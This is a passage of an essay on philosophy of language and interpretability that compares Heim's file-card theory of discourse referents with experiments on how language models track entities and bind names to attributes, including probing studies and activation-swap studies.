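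Hans Kamp published a closely related theory in 1981. In it, the listener builds a structure of discourse referents and conditions on them. A negated sentence goes into a smaller structure inside this one, and pronouns in later sentences can't refer back to the referents introduced there. The linguist Roberts credits Kamp, Heim and a few others with the idea that interpreting an utterance updates the context, whereas older theories held that it yields a proposition.

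Partee (2015) calls it a radical idea of Heim's that definite and indefinite phrases are both best viewed as variables. Recanati's files are supposed to be about something real, even when they fail to be, but Heim's cards belong to a conversation and work just as well when there is nothing for them to be about. If Fido had bitten Beth as well, two assignments would be left, and nothing in the theory would make card 1 about Ann rather than Beth. If no woman had ever bought a dog, no assignment would be left and the text would be false, but cards 1 and 2 would still be in the file, and a story could go on using "it" and "her".

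Like a mental file, a Heim card has a stable label, since it keeps its number whatever is written on it. But the truth of the text depends only on whether some individuals fit the entries, as a descriptivist would hold. A language model could follow every discourse referent correctly using only such labels and entries.

### Sentences that set up nothing

Schuster and Linzen tested whether models follow Karttunen's patterns. They gave four sizes of GPT-2, and GPT-3 with about 175 billion weights, a context such as "John owns a dog" or "John doesn't own a dog". They then compared the probabilities of two continuations. "It has a red collar" needs a dog, and "It is not a big deal" doesn't. A model passed an item if the collar sentence took a larger share of the two probabilities after the first context than after the second. The models passed almost every item with negation, "want" and "fail",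 but were at about chance with "doubt". (People were inconsistent there too. Some took the noisiness of a rat as a reason to doubt that Carla had bought one.)

A model might pass without keeping track of any dog if it had only learned that "it" after a negated sentence often refers to nothing. So Schuster and Linzen ran a second experiment with two nouns in each context. After "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat", a sentence about the dog should be more probable than one about the cat. People got nearly all of these right, but no model did. The models did much worse when they had to be right for all four arrangements of the two nouns and the two clauses. The smallest GPT-2 preferred the same noun in all four arrangements on 52.3 per cent of items, so it was hardly using the context. GPT-3 did this on 7 per cent of items. When GPT-3 wrote its own continuations, about a fifth still referred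 to the thing that didn't exist.

Zhu and Frank (2024), in *LIEDER*, tried to find out which rule the models break. Their contexts mention the same kind of thing twice, as in "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too", with or without a negation in each half. The next sentence is about "the dog" or "the dogs". If there is one dog, only the singular is right, and if there are two, only the plural. They tested five Llama models and two older OpenAI models, and collected ratings from 80 people. Every model scored at or near the maximum on giving "the dog" a higher probability after one dog than after none. The models had trouble telling one dog from two. Only the largest Llama 3 model did better than chance at giving "the dog" a higher probability when John's dog was the only one than when there were two, while people scored 75 per cent.

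Zhu and Frank conclude that the models don't follow Heim's rule that each indefinite opens a new card. Changing the second phrase to "a different dog" significantly improved the scores. They suspect that models tie a discourse referent to each distinct noun phrase, which works for "a cat and a dog" but fails when "a dog" appears twice. That would mean the models match descriptions, so the diagnosis matters, but I have two doubts about it.

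The same models nearly always gave "the dogs" a higher probability after two dogs than after one, which they shouldn't have done if they had merged the two. The test also relies on a stronger inference than Heim's rule supports. The rule demands a new card, but the definitions allow an assignment to give both cards the same dog, in case John and Mark share one. Readers who conclude that there are two dogs go beyond the rule, so a model can fail to draw that conclusion and still open cards correctly.

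Zhu and colleagues extended the tests to "every", "if", "or" and double negation, with six small or older models and 104 people. "Every farmer worked in the field. He dreamed of the harvest" is odd because the farmer's card lasts only until the end of the sentence with "every". The Llama models got about 75 per cent of these right, and people got nearly all of them right. With "if" and "whenever", the models did better than people. In one variant, people preferred the continuations that the theory rules out, while the models' preferences matched the theory. So a high score doesn't always mean that a model reads as people do. They couldn't test GPT-4o, because OpenAI's interface doesn't give the probability of a text that the user supplies, so these scores are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

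### Boxes and bedrooms

Nothing changes in those contexts, but most stories involve change. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) listed the contents of seven boxes, then up to twelve operations that put objects in, took them out or moved them. The model had to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains", and an answer counted only if it named exactly the right objects. The objects were random, so the model could not rely on knowing that eggs often end up in bowls. The baseline was a program that guessed among the objects mentioned in the same clause as the box.

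GPT-3 and two versions of Flan-T5, a smaller model, mostly repeated the boxes' original contents. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the baseline, and it still got more than a quarter of the boxes right after seven operations on them. When Kim and Schuster compared more models from the GPT family, those trained on computer code did better than those trained mainly on text, possibly because code is full of variables that change value. A follow-up with Shubham Toshniwal, *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), found the same advantage in models with public weights.

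Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, think the boxes task is more like a puzzle than reading. They wrote short stories in which, say, Mia tidies her room, puts a pen in a box, moves a coin from a drawer to a basket, and finds a wallet there, and then asked where one of the objects ended up. The 48 participants had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer. They averaged 79.3 per cent when choosing between two continuations and 75.3 per cent when they had to name the place themselves. In the naming task, their accuracy fell from 87.2 per cent with one object in one place to 65 per cent with three objects and several moves, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, stayed close to 100 per cent throughout. On the choice between continuations, the Pythia models, whose training data is public,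 rose from 53.5 per cent with 70 million weights to 89.6 per cent with 12 billion. They reached the human level at 410 million weights, far below the size at which models had succeeded at the boxes task.

Replacing the objects with invented words ("pothlard" for "postcard") or absurd ones (a volcano, or happiness) changed the scores by no more than three points, so the models weren't guessing from what usually goes where. But they may not have needed to keep track of the objects. In every example printed for the open question, the last sentence that mentions the object also gives its final place, so a model could copy the place from that sentence. Some of the two-way choices are easier still, because the wrong continuation names a place that the story never mentioned. The boxes task asks what a box contains, which requires the model to combine several sentences, and this may explain much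 of the gap between the two sets of results.

### Is there a running record?

If a model keeps something like a card on each object, a probe should be able to read the object's current state from the model's activations. In 2021 Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas tested this with texts that described beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions to pour, mix or drain the liquid. Probes on two models, T5 and BART, gave the right state for 75 to 76 per cent of the beakers.

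Kim and Schuster reanalysed the results and found that 62.7 per cent of the states were the same as at the start, because an instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers. Many other beakers were empty, which can be inferred from a single word such as "drain". These easy cases made up 87.6 per cent of the total, and the probe was right on 86.8 per cent of them. It was right on 3.1 per cent of the rest. The original experiment therefore gives almost no evidence that the activations contained an updated state.

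Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models on a simpler task, giving the order of a row of objects after a series of shuffles, and studied how the models did it. The models combined neighbouring shuffles into one, then combined the results, and so on through the layers. Li and colleagues found no evidence that they worked out the order after each shuffle in turn. Shuffles can be combined without knowing where any object is, because "swap the first two, then swap the last two" amounts to the same rearrangement whatever the objects are. Eight shuffles need three rounds of combining instead of eight steps. Some models also worked out early on whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. The activations in the middle layers therefore held summaries of changes, not the positions of objects. The models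 were trained specially for this task, so the result shows what a transformer can learn, but not what it does when it reads a story.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested ordinary pretrained models, mainly CodeLlama-13B, on the boxes task. They read the activations at the last word of "Box 1 contains the", just before the model answers. One set of probes predicted which box each object was in. For the objects mentioned in the text, their accuracy stayed below 30 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box being asked about, and reached nearly 90 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So the model had worked out the contents of that box, but apparently not those of the other six. If the model had applied the operations one by one, the probes should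 also have found the box's earlier contents in earlier layers, but they did not. The model seems to collect the relevant information all at once, when it reaches the question.

Tang and colleagues also found out how the model takes an object out of a box. The activation at the object's name in the "remove" sentence carries a tag that makes the model less likely to give that name in any answer, whichever box the question is about. The original test never exposed this, because each kind of object occurred only once. They wrote new cases that should go wrong, and many did:

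- The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. CodeLlama left the peach out of Box 0 in 62 per cent of cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B in 1 per cent.
- There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text removes the one in Box 0. The models left the pill out of Box 3 in 56 and 27 per cent of cases.
- The text removes the hat from Box 0, although the hat is in Box 3. The models left it out of Box 3 in 84 and 49 per cent of cases.

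Deleting the tag brought back the missing object in most of the failures with pills and hats, which is good evidence that the tag caused those failures. A clerk with a card for each pill would not make the pill mistake, since the entry would go on only one card. The test is a little unfair, though. The pill sentences call both objects "the pill", and by Heim's rule a second "the pill" should go on the card of the first. The hat sentence is itself a mistake, and readers may not know how to interpret it. The peach is the cleanest case, and the larger model hardly ever failed on it.

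### One cup in several worlds

A story can give one thing incompatible properties if they belong to different contexts. A flower may be red in reality, purple in a portrait and white in someone's beliefs. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called such contexts mental spaces and held that paintings, beliefs, memories and hypotheses all set them up by the same operation. Formal semanticists usually treat these cases separately because they obey different logics.

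In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for Fauconnier's single operation in three models with about three billion weights each. A typical text was "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green", followed by a neutral sentence that ended on "the cup". At that last mention, probes on Qwen2.5-3B recovered the real colour with 96 per cent accuracy and the colour in the painting with 94 per cent, where chance was 25 per cent.

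They then used interchange interventions on a few directions in the activation, trained to control which colour the model gives. With four directions, the swap always produced the painted colour, but random directions already did so 58 per cent of the time. Directions trained on one kind of context also worked on the others. For example, directions trained on "if things were different" could change the answer about what Alice believes or what was true yesterday. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 the effect within a single kind of context, this transfer scored 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71 in the three models. Belief was no more separate from hypotheses than from the other contexts. Because the directions were found by optimisation, they might have worked by a route that the model doesn't normally use, but a chance fit to paintings or beliefs would be unlikely to carry over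 to other contexts.

Steele and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the colour and the choice of context in separate places, which they call a value slot and a router. In "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", the past belief shares a value slot with Alice's present belief but has its own router. "Might" was an exception, because when the models were told what someone believes and what they might believe, they tended to give the actual belief for both.

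The activation at "the cup" was close to the sum of one part for the cup and another for the context, and the cup's part was the same for reality and the painting. That looks like a card that stays the same while its entries vary, but the word "cup" was also the same in both contexts, and its own vector could account for much of the constant part. The colours also weren't stored very firmly with the cup. When the text also described a bowl, probes at "cup" could read the bowl's colours almost as well as the cup's, and the small difference disappeared after about sixteen sentences of filler. Steele and colleagues take this to mean that the model retrieves the colour from the earlier sentences when it is needed.

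### Re-reading instead of filing

People who have finished a page have to rely on what they stored, which is one reason to think they have mental files. A transformer can still draw on its activations at every earlier word. Kim and Schuster point out that a fair comparison would let people look back at the text before answering, and they themselves had no trouble with the boxes when they could look back. A program that stores nothing about any object would also do well on the ordinary boxes task. Asked about Box 3, it would find every clause containing "Box 3", collect the objects, and cross out those that a later clause removes. In the stories, it would need only the last sentence about the object. Such a program only matches descriptions, and no part of it stands for one particular box.

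Some variants of the task are harder for such a program. Kim and Schuster added the operation "Move contents of Box 1 to Box 2", which doesn't name the objects, so no clause links them to their new box. They also tried texts with a big brain and a small brain, in which a reader could tell which one "the brain" meant only by knowing what was in the box at that point. GPT-3.5 did better than the baseline on both at first, but fell towards it quickly as the operations added up. Even after extra training on these formats, T5 made almost all its errors on examples that depended on context. We would expect this from models that don't keep the contents of every box up to date. Newer models can get round the problem by writing out their reasoning, for example by listing the contents after each operation, which keeps a running record in the text.

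Errors don't show that a model lacks files, however. File theory is a theory about people, and the people in Drożdż and Heilbron's experiment got about a quarter of the open questions wrong. Re-reading doesn't rule files out either, because the model still has to find the clauses about the right thing. It might find them by the word "cup" or by a label it attached when the text first mentioned the cup. In nearly all these tests each thing has its own noun or number, so both methods give the same answer. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the label and leave the words alone.

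## Experiments that swap activations to find binding identifiers

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) changed the binding identifiers inside a model without changing the text it read. One of their texts says "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", and the model has to say which city Bob lives in. Feng and Steinhardt drew the names and countries at random, so the model can recall Thailand's capital from training but has to get Bob's country from the text. Most of their results on this task, which they call CAPITALS, come from LLaMA-30B, a Meta model with about 30 billion weights.

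They proposed that the model gives each pair in the text an abstract number, 0 for Alice and France and 1 for Bob and Thailand, and stores the number both at the name and at the country. To answer a question about Bob, it retrieves the country with the same number as Bob. They wrote Γ_E(e, k) for the activation at an entity e in pair k, and Γ_A(a, k) for the activation at an attribute a in that pair:

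Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)
Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f part depends only on which person or country it is, and the b part depends only on the number of the pair. The vectors b_E(k) and b_A(k) make up the binding identifier for pair k. The two vectors can differ, as long as later layers match b_E(1) with b_A(1).

### Moving activations from one text to another

If this is right, activations from different texts should be interchangeable, a property that Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. Suppose a second text puts Carol in the capital of Japan and Dave in the capital of Peru. The experimenters replace the activations at "France" in the first text with those at "Japan", at every layer, and keep the first text's other activations fixed. Japan was in pair 0 of its own text, so the model should now place Alice in Tokyo and leave Bob in Bangkok. Experiments of this kind came out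 as predicted. The activations at "Japan" came from a text without Alice in it, so they can't have contained anything about her. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the name as well, the model placed the new person in the new country and had no clear preference when asked about the old one.

The model might instead have linked names to countries by the words' positions in the text. In the models Feng and Steinhardt studied, a token's position matters only when attention compares it with another token, so an experimenter can change the position assigned to an activation without changing the activation itself. They moved the two names past each other in small steps until they had swapped positions, then did the same with the countries. The answers hardly changed, which they call position independence. Countries moved later in the text became slightly more probable, but this happened whichever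 person the question was about, so they treated it as a bias and corrected for it.

### Swapping only the identifiers

The sharpest test changes the b part and leaves the f part alone. Nobody can read b_A(0) off an activation, because only the sum is visible, but it is possible to estimate the difference between two identifiers. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second country over 500 texts and subtracted the average at the first country. Since the countries were random, they cancelled out and left

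Δ_A = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

They then added Δ_A to the activation at "France" and subtracted it from the activation at "Thailand":

France: f_A(France) + b_A(0) + Δ_A = f_A(France) + b_A(1)
Thailand: f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1) − Δ_A = f_A(Thailand) + b_A(0)

"Alice" still carries b_E(0). When the question is about Alice, the model retrieves the country with number 0, which is now Thailand, and answers Bangkok. For the same reason, it answers Paris for Bob. If the experimenters also swap the identifiers on the names, Alice and France both have number 1, so the model answers Paris for Alice again.

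| Identifiers swapped | Alice, Bob | France, Thailand | Predicted city for Alice | Answers that agree with the text (first person, second person) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Paris | 99%, 100% |
| Countries only | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Bangkok | 0%, 3% |
| Names only | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Bangkok | 0%, 1% |
| Both | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Paris | 97%, 99% |

Random vectors of the same size had no effect, with scores of 97 per cent or more in every condition. After the swap, the score fell to nearly zero because the model gave the other person's city almost every time. If the swap had only damaged the activations, the model would have guessed between the two countries and got about half of the answers right.

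Swapping identifiers also affected reasoning over several steps. Feng and Steinhardt added facts to the prompt, such as that the person living in Edinburgh likes the colour rust, and asked LLaMA-65B which colour Elizabeth likes. The model had to go from Elizabeth to her country, to its capital, and then to the colour. It was right 73 to 79 per cent of the time without a swap, 24 to 28 per cent after one swap, and 71 to 77 per cent after both.

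### How general the identifiers are

Feng and Steinhardt also tested which other vectors could serve as identifiers. They first gave both pairs in a text the same identifier, which reduced the accuracy of LLaMA-13B to chance. They then added a vector to each pair, using linear combinations of two differences between identifiers that they had measured in texts with three pairs. The model became accurate again when the vectors for the two pairs were far enough apart, even if some of the coefficients were negative. The identifiers are therefore points in a continuous space rather than a fixed list of symbols, and the model confuses points that are close together.

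Identifiers from one task also worked in another. Feng and Steinhardt removed the identifiers from CAPITALS texts with three pairs and replaced them with ones estimated from CAPITALS or from other tasks. With identifiers from CAPITALS itself, the model was right 88 per cent of the time (chance is 33 per cent). It scored 87 per cent with identifiers from a task that lists both names before both countries, 80 per cent with identifiers from a task about who likes which fruit, and 71 per cent with identifiers from a task about coloured shapes. With random vectors, it scored 31 per cent. The swaps worked on most tasks, and more reliably in larger models, in both the LLaMA and Pythia families.

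They also found a task that a model solved differently. The text lists options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then gives a film review, and the model has to answer with the letter for the review's sentiment. LLaMA-30B couldn't do this, so they used Tulu-13B, which has extra training in following instructions. They exchanged the letters in a second text, so that "Negative" had the letter A, and copied the activations at the last part of each option into the first text. Nearly all the answers switched. Copying binding identifiers should have changed nothing, because the words there were the same in both texts and came in the same order. The model had apparently stored the letter itself at the option, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) cites a later argument that models may answer multiple-choice questions by finding the right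 option's place in the list and then giving the letter at that place, so the details of the task may matter.

### Order of mention

Feng and Steinhardt did not say what the identifier encodes. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that it mostly encodes the order in which things are mentioned. Their texts describe seven objects in seven boxes, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and ending with "Box Z contains the". They took the activations at the box's letter in that last sentence and found the direction along which they varied most. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the activations were arranged along this direction in the order the boxes appeared in the text.

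Pushing the activation at "Z" along this direction moved the model's answer down the list. In one text the objects were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. Steps of increasing size changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", "map", "map" again, "string", "watch" and "meat". The model repeated "map" and skipped "coat", which suggests that each place in the list corresponds to a range of positions along the direction, and that the steps didn't always move the activation from one range to the next.

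Filler words such as "I will find out that" move every box further along in the text without changing the order in which the boxes are mentioned. Dai and colleagues found that the direction tracked this order closely and the position in the text hardly at all. They also wrote texts that mention objects and boxes without saying that any object is in a box, such as "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The order numbers of objects and boxes still matched almost as closely as before. The direction therefore mainly records the order of things in a list, which the model can use to pair them up if the text relates them. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) notes that this cue becomes noisy in the middle of longer lists.

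Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, extended this to texts that say several things about each person, such as where Sean and Jose were born and where they live now. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the activation at "Berlin", where Jose lives, contained one number for Jose and another for the relation of living somewhere. Plotted together, the activations for all the places formed a rough grid, with a row for each person and a column for each relation. When they moved an attribute's activation across this grid, the attribute's score was highest in its own cell and fell gradually with distance. Moving activations in random directions had little or no effect. When they shuffled the facts about the second and third people, a decoder fitted to the unshuffled texts still explained about 80 per cent of the variation in the numbers. The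 relation number therefore seems to come from how the text first sets out the relations, rather than from the word order in each later sentence.

This grid looks a lot like Heim's numbered cards, with one row per card. But its location in activation space varied by subject, so a decoder trained on one subject could do badly on another until the researchers added a correction. The texts were also synthetic, and in real documents the researchers could find the grid when the text resembled their training examples.

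### Looking something up

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, how a model uses order numbers. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink without seeing what the other does, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds.

They call the pattern they found a lookback. The model copies one piece of information, such as a character's order number, to two places. One copy, the address, goes to a token that also holds the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model will need the payload. Attention at that token compares the pointer with the addresses and fetches the payload stored with the matching address. In these stories the model does this twice, first using the character and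 the container to fetch the order number of the right drink, then using that number to fetch the drink.

An interchange intervention separates the two steps. In one story, beer is the first drink, coffee is the second, and the right answer is coffee. In another, the characters and containers come in the opposite order and the drinks are new, so the right answer, tea, is the first drink. Prakash and colleagues took the activation at the last token of the second prompt and put it into the model's run on the first prompt. When they did this after layer 56, the answer became tea, so by then the activation contained the drink itself. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer became beer, which is wrong for both stories. At that stage the activation apparently contained something like "the first drink", and the model retrieved the first drink in the first prompt's story.

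A pointer and an address only have to match each other. When Prakash and colleagues exchanged the order information at the characters and containers, the answer changed only if they also kept the activation at the drink fixed. Otherwise the copies in the pointer and the address changed together and still matched, as the names and countries did after a double swap.

In these models, a name's activation needn't contain anything about the person. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that it can still contain an address, which a later token links to the attribute. The activation at "Alice" is therefore more like a dot on Strawson's railway map than a card with "France" written on it.

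### Pictures and words

Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi, in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, repeated Feng and Steinhardt's tests on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. The image might show a green sphere and a red cube, with the text "The green object contains item P. The red object contains item I." They asked the model what the sphere contains. The text doesn't mention a sphere, so the model has to connect the sphere in the image with "the green object" in the text.

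Swapping the identifiers at the objects in the image reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to 0 per cent for one object and 5 per cent for the other. Swapping them at the items in the text had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to 100 and 95 per cent. So the image and the text seem to share identifiers. Saravanan and colleagues also replaced the activations for the sphere with those for an object from another image, such as a cone of a different colour. The model's output then placed item P in the cone, although according to the text item P was in the green object. Colour was needed to connect the sphere with its item, but once they were connected, an object of the wrong colour could replace the sphere.

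In images, the identifier probably comes from where things are. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that vision-language models use visual space as an index that doesn't depend on what the objects look like. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces most of the ordering signal to the image encoder and a smaller part to the language model, and reports that strengthening the signals corrected mistakes on natural images. Training on images may also change how a model handles text. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that it made binding in text less dependent on position, although the strategy varied with the image encoder and the random starting point of training.

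### Where the identifiers come from

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb trained networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens instead of words, and the pairings were new in each one, so a network couldn't just learn that Bob is tall. To test for a binding identifier, they took the activation at the last "Bob", subtracted the average activation for questions about the second pair and added the average for questions about the first. If the network relied on an identifier, it should then answer "friendly". They tested this on names they hadn't used to compute the averages.

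With many different tokens in training, the answer always switched. It switched 23 per cent of the time with only five tokens, and 44 per cent of the time when every token had appeared in training only as a name or only as an attribute. The design of the network mattered much less. A multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, also switched every time. In a related task, continuing patterns such as ABA and ABB, Li and Webb tried three transformers with some feature removed, and these switched between 90 and 100 per cent of the time. The perceptron reached the same level but needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. Li and Webb conclude that varied data is the main cause of such mechanisms. This makes sense, because a network trained on the same few names with the same few attributes can memorise them, while one that keeps getting new pairings has to learn a procedure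 that works for any names.

The result is less informative about what the identifier is, because the number of a pair in these sequences is also the slot it occupies. In one test, Li and Webb reversed the two pairs, which doesn't change the right answer, and then copied in the output of certain attention heads from the original order. They looked for heads that would make the network give the attribute now in the right answer's old slot, and found two. "Which slot" is therefore a good description of what these heads pass on. A large model reading ordinary prose doesn't have fixed slots, so its identifiers may need to be more flexible.

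### Three marks of a file

A mental file has to survive changes in its contents. The binding identifier survives changes made by experimenters, since a new country or object can take over an old identifier and the model goes on using it. Changes within a story are harder to study. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) examines only a single swap of the contents of lettered boxes. The identifier should also survive a change of wording. The sphere example is encouraging, because the question and the text refer to the sphere in different ways. Dai and colleagues used a text about a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, which later says that the person living in Canada is female. From the activation at "female", their decoder picked out the right person about 95 per cent of the time. But in their example the text mentions the people and their countries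 in the same order, so a model that tracked only this order would do just as well.

Files should also keep two things apart when their contents are identical, as with the moths. None of these experiments tested exactly that. Feng and Steinhardt came closest, with texts about people who each have a name, a country and a hobby. In one version both people have the same name, such as a Carol from Italy and a Carol from Japan, and the question uses the country to pick out one of them. The model answered perfectly, and swapping the identifiers reversed its answers. But the two Carols still differ in country, and a question about one of them has an answer only if it mentions some difference between them.

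The evidence best supports the idea that attributes with the same identifier combine without a further premise. The image experiment is close to the test of giving the hat the same identifier as the bicycle. The object's shape comes from the image and its item comes from the text, and changing only the identifier at the object makes the model assign the sphere the other object's item. The results are more complicated when one thing has several attributes in the text. In a 2025 version of *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui put three objects in one box at scattered points in the list. They needed more than 20 directions to recover the objects' order numbers from the activation at the box, but only a few when each box held one object. So the box's activation may contain something like a list of places to look, and the attributes of one thing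 needn't share a label.

### Is it only "the second one mentioned"?

A descriptivist can accept all of these results and say that the identifier is a short description. In a text about two people, "the second one mentioned" fits only Bob, so the model could be picking him out because he fits that description. The work on order supports this. The pointer that Prakash and colleagues moved between stories led the model to tea in one and beer in the other, much as "the 44th president" would have picked out a different man if the election had gone the other way.

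The double swap counts against the descriptivist reading. After that swap, Alice carries the vector that normally goes with the second person mentioned, although she is the first. Read as a description, the vector is false of her and true of Bob, yet the model still places her in Paris at least 97 per cent of the time. Its answer depends on whether the name and the country have matching vectors, not on whether the vectors are true of anything. Kripke's Gödel case is similar, since the speaker's information is still about Gödel although the description fits Schmidt. Position independence is further evidence against the descriptivist reading, because it suggests that the model doesn't count the names again when the question arrives. Vectors with negative coefficients are too, because they work as identifiers although it is hard to say what order of mention they would stand for. The descriptivist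 might answer that they stand for points on a scale from earlier to later, but the model doesn't need anything in the text to be at those points.

These results suggest that the model usually makes its labels from order of mention and uses them by matching. But the model could still pick Alice out by a different description, being called Alice, and use the identifier only to connect her to France. The question about Alice contains her name, and the model presumably finds her identifier by looking for that word earlier in the text. A story in which Alice and Bob exchange names halfway through would help to separate these possibilities, since a label for a person should stay with the person when the name moves, but none of these experiments used one.

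## What binding looks like with many entities at once

Most of the texts in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments had only two or three pairs, and a label that records order of mention works well for so few. Longer lists are harder. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* tests this with lists that give each entity a task, followed by filler and a question about one entity. It reports the list length at which accuracy falls halfway from the model's score on a single pair to chance. Most Pythia models reached that point at three to six pairs, and the one with 12 billion weights did no better than the one with 1.4 billion. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights got to 24 pairs, the longest list in the test. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models given long lists still use order of mention, along with two other kinds of information.

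### Three ways to find what Ann loves

Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of texts in which each kind of information would lead to a different answer. This is their example:

| Order | The Tim text | The Ann text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ann loves ale. | Joe loves ale. |
| 2 | Joe loves jam. | Ann loves pie. |
| 3 | Pete loves pie. | Pete loves jam. |
| 4 | Tim loves tea. | Tim loves tea. |
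| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

Without intervention, the model answers "tea" to the question about Tim. The experimenters took the activation at the last token of the Ann text, at a middle layer, and put it into the model's run on the Tim text. At that layer, the last token already holds information about where to look but doesn't yet hold the answer.

If that information is a position, the activation holds something like "second", because Ann is in the second sentence of her text. The second sentence of the Tim text is about Joe, so the model should answer "jam". If the model instead uses the lexical mechanism, the activation holds the word in the question, "Ann", and the model should answer "ale", which goes with Ann in the Tim text. If it uses the reflexive mechanism, the activation holds a pointer to the answer itself. Ann's answer was "pie", which also occurs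 in the Tim text, so the model should answer "pie" even though Pete loves pie there.

Models need something like the reflexive mechanism because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose the text says "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?" The model hasn't read "tea" when it processes "Tim", so the activation at "Tim" can't record that he goes with tea. But the activation at "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim". When the question mentions tea, the model retrieves that pointer and follows it to "Tim".

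A pointer to pie and the word "pie" would produce the same answer in this experiment. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the answer in the Ann text to "cod", which doesn't occur in the Tim text. The model did not answer "cod" after the swap, but it did when they swapped activations one layer later. So the earlier activation held a pointer, which had no match in the Tim text, and the later one held the answer itself. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also separates order from word identity, locating them in different sets of directions within the vectors that attention compares.

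### Twenty groups in one text

The main experiments used texts with 20 groups, such as 20 objects in 20 boxes, or 20 musicians who each played a kind of music on an instrument. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion weights, on these two tasks, and tested two of the nine on all ten of their tasks. When position pointed to the start or end of the list, it determined the answer almost alone. In the middle, it explained only about 20 per cent of the answers. Many of the others came from the lexical or reflexive mechanism, and the rest were mostly from groups close to the one position pointed to. Position seemed to give the model only an approximate place in the list. The difference between the ends and the middle probably explains why earlier studies found only position, since in a list of two or three nearly every group is first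 or last.

The mixture also depended on where the answer came in its group. Models relied mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last and on the reflexive one when it came first, which is consistent with the argument about looking back.

To test whether the three mechanisms are enough, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula for the score of each group i in the list:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = L] + w_ref · [i = R]

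P, L and R are the groups that the position, the lexical signal and the reflexive pointer pick out. The square brackets equal 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each raise the score of only one group. N is a bell curve centred on P, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. Its width σ varies with P and is greatest when P is in the middle of the list. The weights w_lex and w_ref also vary with the group.

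They fitted the formula to 70 per cent of the combinations of P, L and R, and tested it on combinations left out of the fitting. On a scale where 1 means identical probability distributions, the formula scored 0.95 against the real outputs of Gemma 2 2B on the music task, and 0.92 to 0.94 against those of Qwen2.5-7B. A rule that always chose the exact group P scored 0.44 on Gemma, which is worse than giving all 20 groups equal probability (0.50). Much of this failure comes from allowing only the exact group, since the bell curve alone, without the other two signals, scored between 0.69 and 0.84. The formula predicts averages over 150 swaps for each combination, so it may miss what happens in a single text.

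The 20 per cent figure comes from swaps that force the three signals to disagree. In ordinary text, all three lead to the same answer. When the experimenters made position agree with one of the other signals, the model consistently gave the answer they shared. When the lexical or reflexive signal matched nothing, the model relied on its imprecise positional signal.

### When the list is long or the names are alike

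Long texts weaken these signals in different ways. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put up to 500 tokens of filler, such as "this is a known fact", between groups, the lexical signal declined. With 10,000 tokens of filler in all, the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. But when they padded shorter lists to the length of a list of 20, the results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists, so the number of things in the text mattered more than its length. *Unable to Forget* (2025) similarly reports that the accuracy of models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion weights fell steadily with the logarithm of the amount of interfering earlier information, however long the whole text was.

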